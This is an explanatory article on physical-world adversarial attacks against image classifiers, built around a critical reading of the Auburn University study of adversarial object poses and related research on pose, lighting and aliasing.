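# Physical-world adversarial attacks on vision systems, and the Auburn University study of object pose

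## What is a physical-world attack on a vision model?

In a physical-world attack on a vision model, someone changes an object, its position, its lighting or its surroundings so that a model whose only view of the scene is through a camera gives a wrong answer. Researchers have misled face recognition systems with printed spectacle frames, and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. The subject grew out of the finding that pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate model mislabel a photograph. Attacks using real objects are harder because the attacker can't edit the pixels directly.

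An object can cause an error even without a sticker. In the Auburn University study *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) only moved and turned computer models of familiar objects, and image classifiers mislabelled most of the resulting views.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

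A classifier is a function f that takes this list and returns one label for the whole image. Current classifiers are neural networks. The numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings the training process has adjusted on labelled photographs, and the last layer produces one score for each class. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores $s_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

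With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The label is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. The probabilities always add up to 1 over a fixed list of classes, so a plain classifier cannot output "none of these" unless the list includes it. High confidence means that one label scored far above the others on the list, so a model can be highly confident about an image that resembles nothing in the training photographs.

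In most of the work discussed here, the list comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings. ImageNet's yearly competition used 1,000 of these categories, with photographs from Flickr and other search engines and one hand-checked label for each photograph. An "ImageNet classifier" is nearly always a model trained on this smaller set. Inception-v3, the Google network that the Auburn group mainly tested, has a clean accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet, meaning that it puts the correct label first for that share of images when nobody has attacked or altered anything.

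People usually photograph a bus upright and whole, from the side or the front. This view is the object's canonical pose. Photographs of a bus lying on its roof are rare on Flickr, so an image of one is likely to be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images on which the model was trained. Clean accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore gives little information about how well the model will recognize the overturned bus.

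A detector must find every object of the listed kinds in a picture, draw a box around each and label it. It can miss an object, report one that is absent, or put the wrong label on a correctly drawn box, so it can fail in more ways than a classifier. It is also harder to attack with a physical object, because it examines many overlapping boxes of different sizes and the attack has to succeed in all the relevant ones.

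### The adversarial example and its pixel bound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen so that a model gives a wrong answer while a person would still give the right one. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

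$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each value within its legal range, rescaled to 0 to 1. They altered photographs of various things so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Random changes are far less effective. On handwritten digits, the classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth the size made it wrong every time.

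Later papers mostly turn the problem round. They fix a budget ε and look for the most damaging change δ that stays within it:

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label y. The attack works if f(x + δ) is wrong. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The L∞ norm takes the largest change to any single value, L2 takes the square root of the summed squares, and L0 counts how many values changed. In an L∞ example from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the network VGG-19 labelled a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, and a change of at most 4/255 per value was enough to change the label.

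The bound is useful in the laboratory because a change this small cannot turn a picture of a robin into a picture of something else, so the experimenter can count every new label as an error without having a person check the image. It has no direct meaning for a real object such as a stop sign, because 4/255 is a change in pixel values. Someone who sticks tape on the sign changes the scene, and the difference between the photographs before and after also includes any changes in the light and the camera.

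Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that pixel norms are poor measures of what people notice, even in digital images. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change, but for most images it is a large one in any of these norms. They also doubt that attackers care whether a change is noticeable. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works under any lighting. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case.

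This disagreement shows up in the definitions. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample, for instance under some distance measure. Gilmer and colleagues drop the requirement of similarity and ask only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake. For physical objects the looser version is the more workable, provided that one keeps the condition that a person would still answer correctly. (A bag over a stop sign fails that condition, since a person cannot read the sign either.) The formula then needs a different shape. Write a for what the attacker does to the scene and c for the circumstances of the photograph, such as distance, weather and sensor noise:

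$$f(\text{photo}(a, c)) \neq y$$

The attacker chooses a, limited by money, access and the risk that bystanders will notice, and has to hope that the error persists for most values of c.

### Three ways to change a scene

The simplest physical-world attack is to move or turn the object. An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera, described by six numbers: three coordinates, plus yaw (turning about the vertical axis), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tilting to one side). An adversarial pose is a pose of an unaltered object that the model misclassifies. Because pose is relative, an attacker who can reach the camera may move that instead. The image also depends on perspective, on which parts of the scene fall outside the frame, and on the background, which changes with the viewpoint. An attacker who changes only the pose controls at most six numbers,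 compared with the 150,528 in an image file, and physical limits restrict the choice further. For example, a bus is easy to park at an odd angle but hard to hang upside down.

An attacker can change the light in a scene without moving the object, by controlling the shape, colour, brightness, direction and timing of a beam. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) points out that the source can stay off until the moment of attack, so there is nothing to find on the object afterwards. Attacks have used both lasers and projectors. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that shines triangular patches of light at scenes in front of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The camera receives the attacker's light along with all the other light in the scene, and adjusts its exposure and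 colour balance, so a beam that works in a dim room may vanish in sunshine. *VIPA* (2026), a paper on projector attacks, reports that it is often hard for such methods to combine a high success rate with stealth in complex scenes or under varying light.

Adding a printed pattern gives the attacker the most freedom over appearance. The designer can set the colour of every printed dot within the edges of a sticker, poster or shirt, so the search can adjust thousands of numbers. In the attack on robots described in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker may place one patch with any content somewhere in the robot's field of view, but cannot touch the model, its training data, the robot's state or the user's typed instruction. The attacker also doesn't need access to the data going into the model. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) traces this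 point to early experiments in which altered images still caused errors after being printed and re-photographed. However, the design must pass through a printer and a camera before it reaches the model. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artifacts and sensing noise among the sources of variation. Patterns on clothing also bend with the cloth.

No attack method is best on every measure. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field's first decade, rates light-based attacks above patches for effectiveness and stealth but below them for robustness to changing conditions. These are the reviewers' star ratings of published work, not results from a common test, so they support at most a rough ordering. The survey also covers attacks that put a small patch on the camera lens, which tamper with the sensor rather than the scene and require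 access to the camera.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The attacker can use it to calculate the gradient, which measures how much each input value pushes the loss up or down and so shows where to make changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its trained settings. It also notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Those queries take much more work when each requires a new print and a new photograph instead of just a file, which is one reason to design a physical attack on a computer first.

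An attacker can also work out a pattern on a substitute model they can inspect, then use it on one they can't. This relies on transfer, which means that an input found against one model also fools another. How often this happens depends on which model the attacker starts from. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer using altered images of handwritten digits. Of the images they built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units. In the other direction, the rate was 6.6%.

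A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 50 photographs of a clean sign, and 40 of 50 once a sticker is on it. The success rate is 80% if all 50 photographs count as attempts, but 75% if only the 40 it originally labelled correctly count, assuming the other ten stay wrong.

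### Deliberate attacks and natural failures

Some vision model errors happen without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. The Auburn researchers cite a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and drove into it, killing the driver. They suggest that the view may have been out-of-distribution, though this is a proposed explanation rather than a finding.

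An error is an attack if somebody chose the input that caused it. The image alone can't show this, because a sign lying on its side produces the same pixels whether a strong wind or a vandal knocked it over. Choosing the input doesn't have to involve any mathematics. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to defeat its face checks, in which people wore masks or held up pictures and videos of someone else.

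The Auburn study is relevant to both deliberate attacks and natural errors. It distinguishes "natural" out-of-distribution inputs from those that an adversary crafts, and places its own work with the natural ones because the objects are ordinary and a crash can leave a real bus in a pose that the model gets wrong. But the researchers found the poses by searching for errors, as an attacker would, and they call them "adversarial poses". Such a search can establish that a pose that fools the model exists, and sampling can estimate what share of all possible poses do so, but neither measures how often those poses occur on a road. An attacker who can arrange the scene needs only one reliable pose, but estimating how often a car will meet the problem by accident requires knowing that frequency.

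## What did the Auburn University study do and find?

Alcorn and colleagues, six researchers from Auburn and one from Adobe, presented their study at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2019. They reported that Inception-v3 correctly labelled a typical object in only 3.09% of randomly chosen poses, although it recognised the same objects well in ordinary views. People usually quote this as a 97% error rate. The networks in the study date from 2012 to 2018, so the result applies to models of that time, and its meaning depends heavily on which poses are counted.

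### Thirty objects in a renderer

The researchers used a renderer, software that turns a 3D model, a camera position and lighting into a 2D image. They bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept 30, each from a different ImageNet category that might appear in traffic. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a cab. The other ten included a traffic light, a parking meter, a German shepherd and a pair of jeans. Each model is a mesh of triangles (9,908 on average) with a detailed image wrapped around it. The researchers avoided free public collections because most of their models lacked good surface images and would have looked unrealistic.

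An object stayed in the set only if it looked realistic to the researchers and Inception-v3 recognised it with high confidence. Without the second condition, a low score on unusual poses could have been due to bad 3D models. As a check, the group rendered each object upright at 12 yaw angles and three distances. The network labelled 83.23% of these 1,080 images correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.78. That accuracy is higher than its 77.45% on ImageNet photographs, but the comparison favours the renders because the researchers had already excluded objects that the network didn't recognise.

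In the main experiments, the researchers showed each object alone against a flat grey, the average colour of ImageNet's pictures, to test recognition of the object itself. Classifiers can sometimes get a label right from the background alone. The test of ordinary views used a white background and different lighting, so pose is not quite the only difference between the 83.23% and 3.09% results.

### Searching for a wrong label

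Write $f_t$ for the probability that the classifier gives to label t, and R for the renderer. Most of the scene stays fixed, namely the object's shape and surface, the background, the camera and the lights, which together make up φ. Only w, the six numbers of the pose, may change. The search looks for

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \underset{\mathbf{w}}{\arg\max}\; f_t(R(\mathbf{w}; \phi))$$

This is the pose at which the classifier is most confident of some wrong label t, for instance "school bus" for a fire engine. To put the object into a pose, the program moves every corner v of the mesh:

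$$v' = R_y R_p R_r\, v + T$$

The three matrices rotate the corner by the roll, pitch and yaw angles, in that order. T then shifts it sideways, vertically, and towards or away from the camera. The centre of the object always stayed inside the frame, but the edges of a very near object could fall outside it.

The simplest way to search is to draw a new pose at random each time and keep the best. This is practical with only six numbers to choose and a fast renderer. The alternative is to follow the gradient, but an ordinary renderer doesn't supply one, because some of its steps are all-or-nothing (for example, a pixel takes its colour from one triangle or from another). The group got round this in two ways. One was to estimate the gradient by finite differences. For each pose number, the program renders the object with that number slightly raised and slightly lowered, then compares the losses:

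$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001$$

The other approach used a differentiable renderer, which smooths over the all-or-nothing steps so that a single calculation can run back from the classifier's output to the pose. This renderer produces lower-quality images and runs several orders of magnitude more slowly.

To compare the methods, the researchers took the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had most often produced for each object and made 50 attempts at each label. Every attempt started from the most promising pose in a preliminary random search and ran for 100 iterations. The median hit rate was 78% for random search, 92% for finite differences and 32% for the differentiable renderer. These rates apply only to labels that random sampling had already reached, so they don't measure the chance of getting an object misclassified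 as an arbitrary label.

Alcorn and colleagues warn that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because they had to match the second renderer's lighting by eye and subdivide its meshes by hand, and some differences remained. They still considered its gradients noisier than those from finite differences. The 78% and 92% are not quite comparable either, because each iteration took 18 renders with finite differences and one with random search. The researchers described each angle by its sine and cosine, which brought the number of parameters to nine, and finite differences need two renders per parameter. A random search with the same number of renders might have closed part of the gap.

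### What the 3.09% measures

For the main measurement, the program drew a million random poses of each object under each of three lighting levels, 90 million in all, rather than searching for a particular error. It recorded how often Inception-v3 gave the right label. The study combined this random sampling with targeted search, which is why later authors classify it in different ways. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) lists it among tests in "non-adversarial" settings, while the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places it on the boundary between adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalization.

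The 3.09% is the median over 30 objects, and accuracy varied widely among them. According to the supplementary materials for *Strike (with) a Pose*, the network was right in 0.29% of the jeep's poses, 3.48% of the school bus's, 26.32% of the street sign's and 49.88% of the umbrella's. The mean is about 7.1%, more than twice the median, because the network did much better on a few objects than on the rest. The error rate across all poses is therefore closer to 93% than 97%. That is still very high, but the percentage also depends on what the sample contained.

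Distance is the biggest complication. The program chose depths uniformly at random from a range 28 units long. The researchers don't give the camera's position for these renders, but they closely matched the set-up for their differentiable renderer to that of the first renderer, and there the object lay between 2 and 30 units from the camera. The ordinary views, on which the network scored 83.23%, were at 4, 6 and 8 units. If the random poses also ranged from 2 to 30 units, almost four-fifths of them put the object farther away than any ordinary view. At 30 units, an object covers about 7% of the area it covers at 8. Many of the failures must therefore involve a small object on a large grey background, and the group found that the correct answers clustered among the nearer poses.

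Later work helps separate the effect of size from that of rotation. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) used the Auburn rendering method to test 38 mostly newer networks on 17 objects. Turning an object about one axis, at a fixed size, lowered the networks' accuracy by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points. Turning it about all three axes and also changing its size lowered accuracy by between 24.5 and 78.2 points. Only the 78.2-point drop is close to the Auburn study's drop of about 80 points. Size matters for ordinary photographs too. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that classifiers do better when one first finds the best zoom setting for a picture and then classifies only that crop.

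Small image size alone, however, did not cause many errors when the object had a distinctive pattern and looked much the same from every side. When the Auburn group repeated the random search with balls, the error rates for three soccer balls were 4%, 4% and 5%. The rates for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball were higher, at 47% and 48%, but many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

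The researchers also tested 15 four-wheeled vehicles at a normal size, keeping them in the centre of the frame and near the camera while changing only pitch and roll. Beside a plot of the results, they report that the network misclassified all 15 vehicles in 83% of the sampled poses, but they don't state whether that percentage describes the poses in the plot. If it does, tilting alone was enough to make the network fail most of the time. The tiny views probably inflate the 97% figure, but a high error rate would probably remain without them. That rate can't be calculated from the published tables.

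Another difficulty is that ImageNet has separate labels for minivan, minibus, moving van, police van, pickup and beach wagon (an estate car), so a minivan labelled "minibus" counts as just as wrong as one labelled "parachute". The eight lowest-scoring objects were all road vehicles of this sort. The study doesn't report how many errors were near misses, but they can't account for all the errors, because the network used 990 of the 1,000 labels at some point, and the typical object received 240 different wrong labels at a confidence of 0.7 or more. Most wrong labels had low confidence, though, with a median of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for correct labels.

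Some poses don't show enough of an object for anyone to identify it. Alcorn and colleagues call it an "ill-posed task" to assign an arbitrary pose to an object category. Abbas and Deny give the example of a hammerhead shark seen from an angle that hides its head, which they say a person would also confuse with another shark. The Auburn group didn't measure how well people do on the same images, a gap that Ollikka and colleagues note in earlier pose studies generally. Anh Nguyen, one of the Auburn researchers, told Gizmodo that people can easily recognise a taxi in the poses that fool the network. The paper's example pictures support him, but the researchers chose them. A pose only counts as adversarial if a person would still give the right answer, so the 97% figure is an upper limit on the share of adversarial poses for the typical object.

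### How small a change is enough?

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how easily a change in pose turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They changed one of the six pose numbers at a time, trying 100 random new values while holding the other five constant. For each starting pose, they recorded the share of new values that caused an error and the smallest change that did so. The table gives the medians.

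| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change found that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% in apparent size |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The changes in the middle column could be large because the new values came from the whole range, so a new pitch angle could turn the object over. The network usually fails on a pose it had got right after a random change of tilt or distance. Sliding the object across the frame causes fewer failures.

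Alcorn and colleagues summarise the last column by writing that a change "as small as" 8.02° of pitch can cause an error. This understates the result, because 8.02° is a median of medians, not the smallest change they found. For many individual poses, a smaller turn was enough. Each figure is also an upper bound on the change needed, because they tested only 100 random values spread over a full circle. The nearest value lies on average almost 2° from the starting angle, so they would usually have missed an error half a degree away.

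The starting poses, however, were unusual views of the objects. They came from the small share of random poses that the network classified correctly, often with low confidence, and the object could be tilted or partly out of the frame. The network correctly labelled 83.23% of upright renders covering a full turn in steps of 30°, so a yaw of 10.31° would not necessarily make an upright bus unrecognisable. The sensitivity isn't limited to unusual views, though. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) describes networks that were trained on renders with evenly sampled camera positions and lighting but still failed on some new renders drawn from the same ranges.

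The pixel and size figures are less reliable than the angles. The shifts of 2.0 pixels sideways and 4.5 pixels vertically correspond to almost equal movements, of 0.09 and 0.10 units, and the paper doesn't explain why one converts into more than twice as many pixels as the other. The 5.4% change in size corresponds to a movement of 0.77 units in depth. Moving an object back by that much reduces its area by 5.4% if it starts about 27 units from the camera, but by about a quarter if it starts 5 units away. Since most of the correctly labelled poses were near the camera, the typical change in size was probably greater than 5.4%.

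Press coverage has confused this experiment, which changed one number at a time, with the random sampling. The 97% error rate comes from random poses across the whole range, but Gizmodo wrote that the networks were wrong 97% of the time when the objects' positions were "slightly altered". In the same interview, Nguyen distinguishes the two problems. He describes a fire engine that needs only a small turn to be classified as a "school bus" as a problem of sensitivity, and treats poses that never occur in the training photographs as a different type of failure. Adobe's own account, *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* (Kunz, 2019), and the survey *RenderBender* (2024) both correctly give the figure as a share of poses overall.

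### Three levels of light

The random sampling used bright, medium and dark lighting. The light was always white and its directional part always shone straight down, so only the brightness changed. For each object, the researchers compared the accuracy under the three settings and took the largest difference. The median of these differences across objects was 2.29 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that accuracy is low whatever the lighting.

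That conclusion holds, but brightness could still matter a good deal. A difference of 2.29 points is large relative to a median accuracy of 3.09%. For example, an object that goes from 2% to 4.29% has more than doubled its score. The network also gets nearly everything wrong already, so worse lighting can't lower its accuracy much further. Measuring the effect of brightness would require varying it on views that the network normally gets right, and the group reports no such test.

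In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object under each lighting setting, then divided the number of labels common to all three lists by the number that appeared on any of them. The median was 47.10%. This overlap suggests that a given pose tends to get the same labels in bright and dim light, though about half the labels changed.

### Do the same poses fool other networks?

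The group next tested whether the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled other classifiers. For each object, they picked 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and gave the images to two other ImageNet classifiers. AlexNet got a median of 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong.

The first percentage, for AlexNet, means very little. In another experiment in the same paper, AlexNet was wrong on a median of 99.67% of poses of these objects chosen at random, regardless of their effect on Inception-v3. Almost any sample of odd poses would therefore have "transferred" to it. The paper has no such baseline for ResNet-50, so it is impossible to say how far the 99.4% exceeds that model's error rate on random poses.

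The wrong labels are better evidence. When AlexNet was wrong, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%. With 1,000 possible labels, networks that erred independently would rarely agree, although some labels come up more often than others and the exact chance rate is unknown. The networks may agree partly because they were trained on the same photographs. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that those photographs leave out uncommon poses and that the networks may also be fragile around familiar ones. They found no training photograph that resembled the adversarial poses they checked, which supports the first idea.

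The test on YOLOv3 included a proper baseline. YOLOv3 is a detector trained on MS COCO, a different collection of photographs with 80 kinds of object. The researchers used the 13 objects that had a counterpart among those kinds and that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views. It was right 81.03% of the time on poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but only 24.50% of the time on poses that had fooled Inception-v3. The second result is the source of the widely repeated figure that 75.5% of the adversarial poses transfer. The drop of 56.5 points between the two results is more useful, because it accounts for the errors YOLOv3 makes anyway.

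Results again varied widely by object. YOLOv3 correctly identified the school bus in only 4 of its 1,350 adversarial poses, but it identified the umbrella in 67.19% of its poses. The figure for the jeans was 69.85%, but MS COCO has no category for jeans, so the researchers counted "person" as correct. The object's size in the image may also explain some of the 56.5 points. The poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly were mostly near the camera, while its confident errors were spread over the whole range of distances, and a detector would probably also have more trouble with small objects. Even so, this is the study's best evidence that the difficulty isn't limited to one network or one set of photographs.

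### Checks against real photographs

All these figures come from renders, so the researchers tried in several ways to show that real photographs behave the same way. They first made 116 pairs of images. For each pair, they found a photograph online, erased the object in Photoshop, and put the 3D model in its place in the same pose. They judged that most of the renders would pass for photographs if seen alone, but they don't report testing this with independent viewers.

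The group compared the network's labels on 56 of the pairs, and the top label was the same for the photograph and the render in 71.43% of them. These pairs showed 17 additional objects, such as a 2014 Mercedes coupé, which the group had chosen because photographs of their exact real counterparts existed. The agreement is reasonably good, but the group made these renders with the differentiable renderer, while the main results, including the 3.09%, came from different objects and a faster renderer.

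As another check, the group collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each of the 30 objects, and rendered the matching object in the same pose. Where the photograph looked out-of-distribution, the network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. The researchers take this as confirmation that their renders are realistic. However, the network mislabelled most renders in strange poses whether or not they matched a photograph, so a figure this high was to be expected.

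The network had also mislabelled all the photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures, but it labelled about 45% of the matching renders correctly. A render therefore doesn't reliably reproduce a particular failure. The researchers also note that their 3D objects were sometimes easier to recognise than the real ones, which counts against the suspicion that poor graphics caused the errors.

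The most direct evidence comes from videos the group filmed of four real objects: a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. Inception-v3 recognised each object in its canonical pose but mislabelled it with high confidence in some frames from strange angles. The network had been most accurate on the umbrella and the street sign in the random sampling, so even the easiest objects had adversarial poses in front of a real camera. The supplementary materials don't say how many frames the group filmed or what share the network got wrong. The videos and internet photographs establish that adversarial poses exist outside a renderer, but the study doesn't give an error rate for real objects in random poses, so there is no real-world equivalent of the 3.09% figure.

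### Training on the adversarial poses

The researchers also tried to fix the problem with adversarial training, which means training a network on examples that fool it. They added 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects to ImageNet and trained an AlexNet on the combined set. They then tested it on a million new random poses of each object and of each of seven new 3D models from categories already in the set, such as a second ambulance.

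On the 30 objects in the training set, the median error rate fell from 99.67% for a standard AlexNet to 6.7%. (The paper's text presents these numbers as an increase in accuracy, but its table shows that they are error rates.) On the seven new objects, the rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so training on the poses of one school bus did little to help the network recognize another. Confident mistakes on the new objects fell somewhat more, from 48.2% to 33.3%.

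The 6.7% probably overstates what the network learned even about the familiar objects. The researchers created 30 additional classes for the new renders and counted either the new label or the existing ImageNet label as correct. All the renders had the same grey background, unlike ordinary photographs, so the network could have used the grey to recognise that an image belonged to one of the new classes. It would then only have had to tell 30 objects apart, perhaps by colour or another feature unrelated to shape. The researchers raise this possibility themselves.

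The researchers expected that training on many more 3D models would produce better results on new objects, but they couldn't test this because no large public collection was good enough and the models were expensive to acquire. In July 2019, Anthony reported in *Auburn Engineering researcher developing 3-D framework to test AI algorithms* that Nguyen had received $175,000 from the US National Science Foundation for the next step, a testing system that would vary the lighting, the background, and the shape and appearance of the objects as well as their pose.

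## Why can a few pixels or degrees change the answer?

Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures: ImageNet's photographs leave out uncommon poses, and the networks are unstable even around familiar ones. They call these hypotheses "orthogonal" because either or both could be true.

The two explanations predict errors in different places. If missing poses were the whole explanation, a network would fail only on views far from familiar ones, whereas an unstable network would also fail close to them. Later experiments support both explanations and suggest that they are connected, because networks are least stable on the images that least resemble their training photographs.

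### Are the poses missing from the photographs?

The Auburn group searched ImageNet for photographs that resembled the adversarial poses. For each of a random selection of misclassified renders, they retrieved the five nearest photographs from the roughly 1,300 training images of the same kind of object. They passed every image through AlexNet and took the output of a late layer, fc7, which is a list of numbers that summarizes the image. The distance between two images is the L2 norm of the difference between their lists.

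None of the photographs looked like the adversarial poses, which supports the first explanation, but the test is fairly weak. The researchers judged the likeness by eye, and the distance measure comes from AlexNet, which mislabels nearly all odd poses. If ImageNet did contain an overturned bus, its AlexNet features might be quite different from those of the overturned render, and the search would miss it.

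The group also searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which cover all the categories. The nearest photographs sometimes came from the wrongly predicted category, so some odd poses seem to resemble another kind of object, at least as AlexNet represents them. The researchers chose which examples to show and don't say how often this happened.

Inception-v3's correct answers clustered around certain rotation angles, while its confident errors were spread almost evenly across all angles. We would expect this if the training photographs covered only some views. The low error rates for soccer balls also fit this explanation, since a ball has no unusual pose, although Alcorn and colleagues point out that the ball's distinctive pattern could be the reason instead.

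Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers to measure how much the photographs vary. Almost all were close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. They conclude that ImageNet is extremely biased in the size and position of objects. They didn't measure rotation, but people who centre a dog's face probably also photograph it the right way up.

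*OOD-CV-v2* (2023) is a benchmark of natural images that differ from the training images in one respect, such as 3D pose, shape or weather. Convolutional networks and transformers lost about the same amount of accuracy on it, even though they process images in quite different ways. This is further evidence that the design of the network is not the main problem.

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), Spandan Madan's group, then at Harvard and MIT, trained networks on some combinations of object category and viewpoint and tested them on others. For example, a network might train on cars from the front and buses from the side, then be tested on buses from the front. Each system had to name both the category and the viewpoint. Using a separate network for each task worked much better on the unseen combinations than sharing one network,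 whereas sharing helped on the combinations in the training set. Both the gaps in the training data and the system's design therefore affect how well it handles unseen combinations.

### How a one-pixel shift changes the output

The classifiers in the Auburn study are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter responds wherever its pattern, such as an edge or a wheel, occurs. If the picture moves by one pixel, the responses should move by one pixel too, a property called shift-equivariance. If the network then adds up the responses over the whole picture, the total should not depend on the pattern's position, a property called shift-invariance.

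This reasoning ignores the fact that most networks also shrink the picture between layers to save computation. A common method is max-pooling with stride 2, which takes the larger of two neighbouring values, moves along by two places and repeats. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with a single row of eight values:

$$0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1$$

The pairs are (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), so the output is 0,1,0,1. Now shift the row one place to the left, moving the first value round to the end:

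$$0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0$$

The pairs are now (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and the output is 1,1,1,1. The pattern in the input is the same, but the outputs now sum to 4 instead of 2.

The operation can be split into two steps. The first takes the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour at every position. For the original row this gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1, and shifting the input only shifts this result. The second step keeps every second value, which gives 0,1,0,1 when starting from the first position and 1,1,1,1 when starting from the second. The problem arises in this second step, because a one-place shift of the input changes which half of the values is kept.

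According to the sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, samples can be discarded safely only if the remaining samples are taken at a rate of at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Otherwise, fine detail shows up as a false, coarser pattern. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards.

The problem grows with each shrinking step. After one step with stride 2, shifts by multiples of two pixels are harmless, but after two steps only multiples of four are, and after three only multiples of eight. Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor for InceptionResNetV2, a later relative of Inception-v3, at 60, so exact invariance can be expected for only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts.

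### How often does the label change?

Azulay and Weiss moved or resized 1,000 random ImageNet pictures by a single pixel. With crops like those used in training, the label changed for 5% to 14% of pictures in the versions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 that they tabulate. When they first shrank each picture to 100 pixels on its shorter side and placed it on a black background, the range was 11% to 29%. These figures include changes from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another, so they are not error rates. The researchers applied the same kind of one-pixel change to every picture rather than searching for one that would change the label, and they judged the difference imperceptible to a person.

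Training details also matter. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries share a design, but one changed its label for 6% of the cropped pictures and the other for 14%.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues, in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017), had already shown that simple rotations and shifts of flat images can make networks misclassify them. They searched for transformations that fool the network, whereas the one-pixel test applies a fixed one. Zhang reports results without a search, from clips in which an ImageNet photograph rotates or shifts slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-50 changed its label between consecutive frames 6.79% of the time in the rotating clips and 4.86% in the shifting ones. Rotation in the plane also disturbs the sampling, because it moves pixels near the edge of the picture farther than those near the centre.

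### What blurring fixes

The textbook cure for aliasing is to blur a signal before discarding any of it. Zhang put a blurring filter between the two steps of max-pooling. In the example, the filter replaces each value with a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. The two outputs become

$$0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.75,\ 0.75,\ 0.75,\ 0.75$$

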